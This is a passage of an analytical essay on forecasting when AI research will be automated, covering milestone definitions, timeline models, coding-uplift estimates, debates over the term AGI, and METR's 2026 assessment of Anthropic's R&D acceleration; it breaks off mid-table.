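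Parity is almost the same test as the automated coder's layoff wording, but Cotra applies it to all of AI research, not just coding. She expects people to still be better than AI at many important subtasks when parity is first reached. In the example of the 400 projects, coding has reached parity but is far from supremacy. It also falls short of Cotra's earlier standard for full automation, under which removing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25 per cent. To meet that standard, the AI alone would have to finish more than 300 projects.

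Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because teams of agents without people would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, and pointed out that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it became barely adequate, so the milestone could easily pass unnoticed. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

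### A model in which people always do something

Thomas Kwa's model, published in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which approaches 100 per cent without reaching it.

Let *S* be the efficiency of software, *C* the company's computing power, *L* its human labour and *f* the automated share of tasks. Software improves at the rate

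d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* describe how much labour and compute contribute, and *β* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The automated share depends on effective compute, *C* × *S*:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/(*CS*))^*v*)

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* describes how quickly automation spreads after that. With *v* at 0.35, near the middle of Kwa's range, doing 99 per cent of the tasks takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute as doing half. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, going from 50 to 99 per cent would take about five years.

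In Kwa's simulations, the median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032. The results depend mainly on *β* and *v*. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

Kwa treats his forecast as one for the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher, but 99 per cent automation is a different kind of milestone. In his model, extra work on one task can't make up for leaving another undone. If people stopped doing the last 1 per cent, research would stop, so AI would not even be adequate in Cotra's sense. In the example of the 400 projects, AI has already passed parity although people contribute far more than 1 per cent. A high share of automated tasks therefore doesn't establish that AI can work alone. Kwa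 rules out full automation as a deliberately cautious simplification, though, and doesn't predict that the last few tasks will never be automated.

### Why the forecasters moved from time horizon to coding uplift

The December model calculated how much effective compute an automated coder would need by extrapolating METR's time horizons. The forecasters had to choose how long a horizon the milestone required. By April 2026, Kokotajlo thought a horizon of one year at an 80 per cent success rate would be enough, while Lifland thought the horizon would have to be 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference partly to Kokotajlo accepting lower reliability, and partly to how they counted time on projects that many people work on at once. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moved one version of the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029.

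The shape of the trend affected the forecast even more. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate that parameter precisely.

The measurements were also becoming less precise. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to distinguish the strongest models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs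 so much more.

He already preferred coding uplift, the labour uplift of software engineers, but thought there was too little data to extrapolate it. By August 2026, extrapolating coding uplift was the forecasters' favourite method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) argued that the uplift corresponding to an automated coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, and that the result depends less on whether growth is faster than exponential.

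Coding uplift is closer to what the milestone is about, but it is hard to measure. METR ran a randomised trial that compared developers' speed with and without AI, and later called the method unreliable. Some developers expected AI to help so much that they refused to take part or withheld tasks. Others ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times from the trial, but believed the true figure was higher.

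### Kokotajlo's figures: about 21 months

The simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Engineers who get no help from AI have an uplift of 1, so subtracting 1 leaves the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were:

- a current uplift of 2, between METR's trial and the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey;
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1;
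- an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives.

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

| Months from August 2026 | Uplift minus 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
| 21 | 19 | 20 |

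Raising the target to 32, the figure in the full AI Futures Model, would add less than four months. The starting point matters more. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the top of METR's range, the milestone would move to about May 2029. A doubling time of 10 months would move it to early 2030, while one of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from Anthropic's surveys, would bring it forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

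A reader of the August update on the AI Futures Project blog asked how a speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers, since any multiple of zero programmers' work is still zero. The objection is strong because the uplift figure can't distinguish an AI that depends on engineers from one that hardly needs them. Engineers would work 20 times as fast if AI did 95 per cent of their coding instantly and none of the rest, but that AI couldn't finish anything alone. They might also work 20 times as fast with an AI that hardly needed them.

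The forecasters assume that AI will eventually do every coding task. In their full model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100 per cent, because they find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important part of coding forever. That is plausible, but the date still depends on how difficult the last few tasks are, and engineers' current speed gives little evidence of that.

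### The forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December model gave later dates than its predecessor even for the same milestone. With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model had implicitly assumed that improvements never get harder to find, so a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Slower expected growth in staff and computing power, the inclusion of experiment compute, and other parameter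 changes each added about a year.

Takeoff also became slower in the median case. In the April 2025 model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about two thirds as long as the one before. In the new model, if research taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. The uncertainty is wide, and in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings still got faster.

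Some newspapers made the revision look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says they compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median of a new one. A median can be much later than the most likely year when a forecast includes a small chance of very long delays. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he now interprets as TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

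By April, both had reversed part of the change. New models had continued the faster growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August, the forecasters combined coding uplift with time horizons and a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him similar dates. I would give this agreement little weight because the same people chose the parameters for every method, mostly by judgement, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

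Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the coding milestone comes about 1.75 years after the story begins. If real events move at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the milestone takes 2.33 years to reach and arrives in mid-2027. He brought his forecast forward by one month because of this comparison.

The forecasters also had very different views of the risk of delay, which their medians don't show. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. From August on, all the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this earlier, so the dates from before August may not be strictly comparable with the later ones.

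### November 2026: the superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Less than three months later, the forecasters shifted their attention to the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined it by another hypothetical choice: a company has one when it would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. Here too, people might still have something to contribute after an AI passed the test.

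All the forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028. Their main reason was a METR assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In their August models, the chance of such a speed-up by November was at most 4 per cent.

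| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. It comes from the few simulations that matched an observation that was very unlikely under the model, and such a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong. The forecasters were still looking for the cause when they published, and had reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later.

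In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the forecasters were updating too quickly. He thinks more experiment compute probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. He also objects that faster AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about how soon a superhuman AI researcher would lead to TED-AI. People who expect that step to take a long time often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, and METR's assessment doesn't address this. The point is a good one, and the forecasters' model is weak evidence against it, since they described its conversion of research ability into general ability as "very rough" when they introduced it in December 2025.

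## Why forecasters turned from artificial general intelligence to the automation of AI research

AI forecasters long asked mostly when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. By 2025, several preferred to ask when AI would automate AI research. Cotra had moved in that direction in 2022, when she lowered her bar for transformative AI. In December 2025, AI Futures Project wrote that in its own work "we basically abandon the term" AGI in favour of more precise milestones, such as the automated coder, and use it only as a loose name for these milestones as a group. Sam Altman was asked when AGI would happen during OpenAI's October 2025 livestream. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said he would rather build an automated AI researcher, and define what that means, than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

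The case for the change has four premises:

1. AGI has no agreed meaning, so a forecast of its date is hard to interpret.
2. AI companies will probably automate their own research before most other work.
3. Automated research would bring AI's remaining abilities sooner, so its date largely determines the date of AGI.
4. Forecasters can track the automation of research inside a few companies.

Premise 1 is a reason to drop AGI as a milestone, but the choice of AI research to replace it depends on the rest.

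### What people mean by AGI

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper. A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the term to a group of researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with all-round ability. They wanted a new term because "artificial intelligence" had come to include chess programs and spam filters. The group was naming a goal and did not need a test for whether a machine had reached it.

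Later definitions set very different standards. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) borrows a definition from DeepMind researchers that compares AI with skilled adults. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) contrasts their view with that of the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first.

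In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors made the most detailed attempt to define the term. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory, and test AI systems on each with tasks adapted from tests for people. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for two abilities and none for storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that under this kind of definition a system has to match people in every ability, so excelling at mathematics can't make up for having no memory.

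| Definition | What AI has to do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not specified |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | No |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Outperform at least 90 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills | No |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Do many things beyond its direct training | No |

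None of these standards corresponds closely to AI research. Most well-educated adults couldn't do an AI researcher's job without years of training, so an AI might score 100 per cent on Hendrycks's scale and still be unable to do it. Another AI might do the job very well but score lower because it forgot everything between projects.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observes that neither named a definition or a test. A test might not have settled the matter. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out what to do, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between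 requests. The benchmark's makers say that even a top score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

### Two dates from one survey

Forecasters often cite a 2023 survey as evidence for premise 1. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasts of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

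The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Estimates for the first question also varied with the form of the answer. Researchers who gave the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

However, vagueness about "AGI" can't explain these gaps, because the survey gave both definitions in full and told people to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt. More likely, most respondents had no settled view. AI Futures Project also suspects that most experts haven't thought much about the question. If so, a question about automated AI research might produce equally unstable answers. Anthropic has had trouble applying its own threshold for automated research, and the definition of a superhuman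 AI researcher has changed twice since April 2025. Premise 1 is therefore a good argument for precise definitions, but a forecaster who accepts it could still choose a precise general milestone, such as TED-AI.

### Would AI research come before other work?

People who expect AI research to be automated early usually point out that examples of code are plentiful and that computers can check whether code works. AI companies are also the first users of their own systems. A company that wants to use an AI in its own research doesn't have to persuade a hospital to adopt it or wait for a regulator to approve it. The company also already understands the work and keeps the benefit. The Information reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had concentrated on coding partly because this could help automate its researchers' tasks. By February 2026, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*,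 the leading American companies had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering.

By contrast, respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues seemed to expect AI research to be automated late. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named one in the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. They also expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, two years longer than before it could install the electrical wiring in a new house.

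Part of this ordering now looks wrong. The respondents thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, as AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. By OpenAI's account, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra helped to formalise and check it. Computers can check both proofs and code, so this supports the idea that AI masters checkable work first. It is much weaker evidence about research taste, because no program can quickly check whether an experiment was worth running.

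A more serious objection is that good research requires general ability. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett develop this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. A researcher has to coordinate with colleagues, use many kinds of software, and keep a complicated project on course for months. An AI that can do all of this could presumably also do most office jobs, many of which are more routine. On this view, companies will be able to automate much of the workforce before they can fully automate research, and the automated researcher will arrive at about the same time as AGI, or later.

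Erdil and Barnett illustrate this with medical scientists. They judged that only 6 of the job's 14 tasks could be done by abstract reasoning alone, and only 1 of the 5 most important. The example suits medicine better than AI research, since the most important task on the list is handling toxic materials safely, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. But AI researchers also need to coordinate and manage long projects, so the objection still applies to their job as a whole.

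It applies less to the milestones that forecasters now use. A company can have an automated coder, or reach parity in Cotra's sense, while people remain better at important parts of the work. Some fields may also put the same ability to use sooner than others. If an AI became able to do research and accountancy on the same day, its developer could put it to work on research that week, while accountancy firms might take years to reorganise. If AGI and the automation of AI research do coincide, forecasting one is as good as forecasting the other, although the automation of research would then give the public no advance warning of AGI.

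### How much the date of AGI depends on it

Premise 3 is the main reason to forecast automated research first. Suppose AGI, however it is defined, requires another 20 years of research at the present pace, and AI automates research after 3 years. If research then proceeds ten times as fast, the remaining 17 years of work take 1.7 years, and AGI arrives after a total of 4.7 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

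| Research still needed, at the present pace | Research automated after | AGI arrives after, with a tenfold speed-up | AGI arrives after, with a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3 years | 4.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 20 years | 8 years | 9.2 years | 14 years |
| 30 years | 3 years | 5.7 years | 16.5 years |

Forecasters can worry less about how hard AGI is only if automation makes research much faster. If automation speeds up research tenfold, automating it five years later delays AGI by 4.5 years, while needing ten more years of research at the pre-automation pace delays AGI by only one year. With a twofold speed-up, the same changes delay AGI by 2.5 and 5 years, respectively.

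In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo considers two limitations of current AI especially plausible obstacles: it learns poorly on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. But he isn't sure AI has to overcome either one to greatly accelerate research, and he expects the necessary breakthroughs to follow soon after it does. Someone who argues that AGI is distant because AI lacks some ability therefore also has to show that AI research requires that ability, or that accelerated research would still be slow to produce it.

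MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about technology in general. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. On the trends described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI's research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, because efficiency would rise tenfold and there would be two and a half times as many chips. If AI matched human effort one year, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large the next. They conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. However, their calculation measures effort rather than discoveries. They expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and experiments in AI research need a lot of compute.

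AI researchers were divided on this premise in 2023. Grace and colleagues presented them with the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Respondents also thought that halving researcher effort over the previous decade would have slowed AI progress less than a slower fall in computing prices. This suggests multiplying the number of researchers might speed up progress less than the premise requires. But many respondents answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress, so the survey's designers suspected some had misunderstood the question.

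Anthropic has another reason to watch for automated research. If AI systems can fully build their successors, the methods people use to secure and monitor them matter more, and the risk of losing control may rise. A company would need to know it had reached this point even if its AI was useless at everything else and so fell short of AGI.

### The case for watching the whole economy

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will have its main effects outside AI research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They estimate that research and development accounted for 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. Investment in equipment and other capital accounted for around half, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for research and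 development.

An AI company should expect to earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will spread through the economy in several disruptive waves, displacing many workers before it transforms science or medicine. They recommend paying more attention to whether AI can do standard office tasks than to whether it can do research.

These figures are good evidence about where AI's economic value will come from, but premise 3 concerns when AI will gain its abilities. AI research could contribute very little to national output and still determine how soon AI can do everyone else's job. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research labour alone can drive rapid progress, because experiments need chips, and they expect most progress to come from more computing power.

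If they are right about computing power, broad automation matters even to someone who only wants to forecast AI's abilities, because sales to ordinary businesses pay for the chips. A company's revenue might then predict the abilities of its next model better than the share of its code that AI writes. The AI Futures Project gives this possibility some weight, since it extrapolates AI revenue as a separate forecasting method.

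Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that decades of better programming tools had not produced an explosion of research. That was fair when they wrote it, but forecasters have since inferred an acceleration from METR's assessment of Anthropic. This acceleration weakens the point, even if it came partly from extra experiment compute.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether any milestone of this sort deserves so much attention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe three stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, and people slowly adopting those products and adapting to them. A better model is only an invention, and is still far from a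 useful product.

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will cause sudden effects, so a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. The paper also suggests that if AGI were such a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. The same objection applies to automated research, since Cotra expects that the adequacy milestone could pass unnoticed.

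Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AGI would transform the economy overnight, but a weaker reason to ignore automated research, because a company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for other organisations to adopt its AI.

Narayanan has acknowledged something close to this exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), based on a talk to machine-learning researchers, he maintained that the normal-technology view is correct unless a future discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He may well think this unlikely, but if recursive self-improvement would prove the view wrong, people who hold it also have a reason to watch how far companies have automated their research.

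### A milestone the public can't see

Premise 4 is true for people with the right access. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they can count the tasks their agents complete, survey their staff, and compare the pace of progress with that of earlier years. Outside forecasters see only what these companies choose to publish. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information had pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, but he didn't reveal what it was, so his readers couldn't judge whether it should change their own forecasts.

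Outsiders can test a model's general abilities more easily than they can tell how much of a company's research is automated. Hendrycks and his co-authors could examine GPT-5 because it was publicly available. Erdil and Barnett expect the public to notice broad automation because its effects would also be visible in employment statistics and company accounts. But a company could automate most of its research with a model it never released, while its customers continued to use an older one. By replacing AGI with automated research, forecasters may have chosen an earlier milestone that the public is much less able to check.

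This is a serious problem because governments need time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions have to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, since human decisions and official schedules won't speed up with the technology. If the first public sign of automated research is a much better model, governments will already have lost some of their time to prepare.

Defenders of the change can reply that secrecy is a reason to demand better reporting. Outside evaluators have already examined some of Anthropic's evidence, and OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to track their progress publicly. Both still depend on companies or legislators granting access. Switching back to forecasting AGI also wouldn't make companies' unreleased models any more visible.

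### Where AGI is still the working term

The term AGI remains common in public debate and in research on general abilities, such as Hendrycks's. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that its definitions mainly suit the financial interests of those who claim to be building it. The history of OpenAI's contracts gives their argument some support.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When they announced their partnership in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when those rights ended. Willison cites a report that under a 2023 agreement, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could measure that, but a company might reach it by selling a fairly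 narrow product to enough people. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. Under the new agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). When reporters asked Brockman that September whether he was officially announcing AGI, he said that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a guiding idea, according to Huxiu.

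Amazon may have agreed to a similar condition. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) described negotiations in which $35 billion of the investment depended on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. According to filings that GeekWire examined the following month, Amazon would have to invest the rest of the money if OpenAI listed its shares or met a milestone whose definition is blacked out.

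## What each milestone says about AI companies in late 2026

The best public evidence on automated research in late 2026 concerned Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data and also published its own figures. That evidence shows that Anthropic had not reached several of the milestones. Whether it had reached others depends on unpublished numbers or on how one reads the definition.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

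METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

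They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, raises the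 opposite possibility, that the company optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra notes that the redacted evidence includes the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

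Progress has jumped this much before without much automation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). AI did far less of the research then. So the pace of progress can nearly double because researchers find a better method, and the index alone can't show that 2026 was different. The finding also makes it less likely that METR's baseline was unusually slow, since most of it falls after the 2024 speed-up.

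The shape of the curve is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic model report, to 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits quite well. If so, progress still accelerated, but part of the measured doubling came from a one-time jump and need not continue.

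*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. For most of the milestones, the doubling matters less than METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

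Two weeks later METR published a separate study that used only public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. This supports the general picture without relying on Anthropic's private data, but tests of public models can't show how fast a company's research is going.

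### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic's June 2026 essay is best known for reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It also includes evidence about experiments and research taste.

In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure how much faster the code runs, not how much faster research gets done, and Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was.

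Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude the work up to that moment, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

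At these moments, the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers on average only if more than two thirds of their decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is decent evidence that the models' research judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

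Anthropic also let agents run a whole safety project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In June, Anthropic thought people were still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

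### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

Kwa tried to work out how much faster researchers would have to be working if they produced eight times as much code. With half of their time going to coding before AI, the simplest formula gives an uplift of 2.83. The answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work:

| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in writing code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
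|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use, sensible researchers spend less time coding, so output can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up can produce the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about eightfold.

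The weak point in the estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code. If the same work also takes 1.83 times as many lines, a rough estimate from an earlier METR trial, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central guess for coding tools alone is about 2.5, and he says some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

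With Redwood Research's constants, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That happens to match METR's lower figure. But Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter and leaves out AI's help with work other than coding.

### Cotra's argument for a tenfold uplift

Cotra reasoned in the other direction, from METR's doubling back to the researchers. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her argument goes as follows:

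1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, and AI researchers speed up only the methods. For overall progress to double, software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiment compute is unchanged, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9.
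3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, it takes still more labour to maintain it, so the uplift may now have to be about 10.

She was struck that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from their internal models.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to where it starts. The table below applies her first two steps to other values within METR's range, assuming that software supplies half of overall progress:

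| Overall pace due to AI | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
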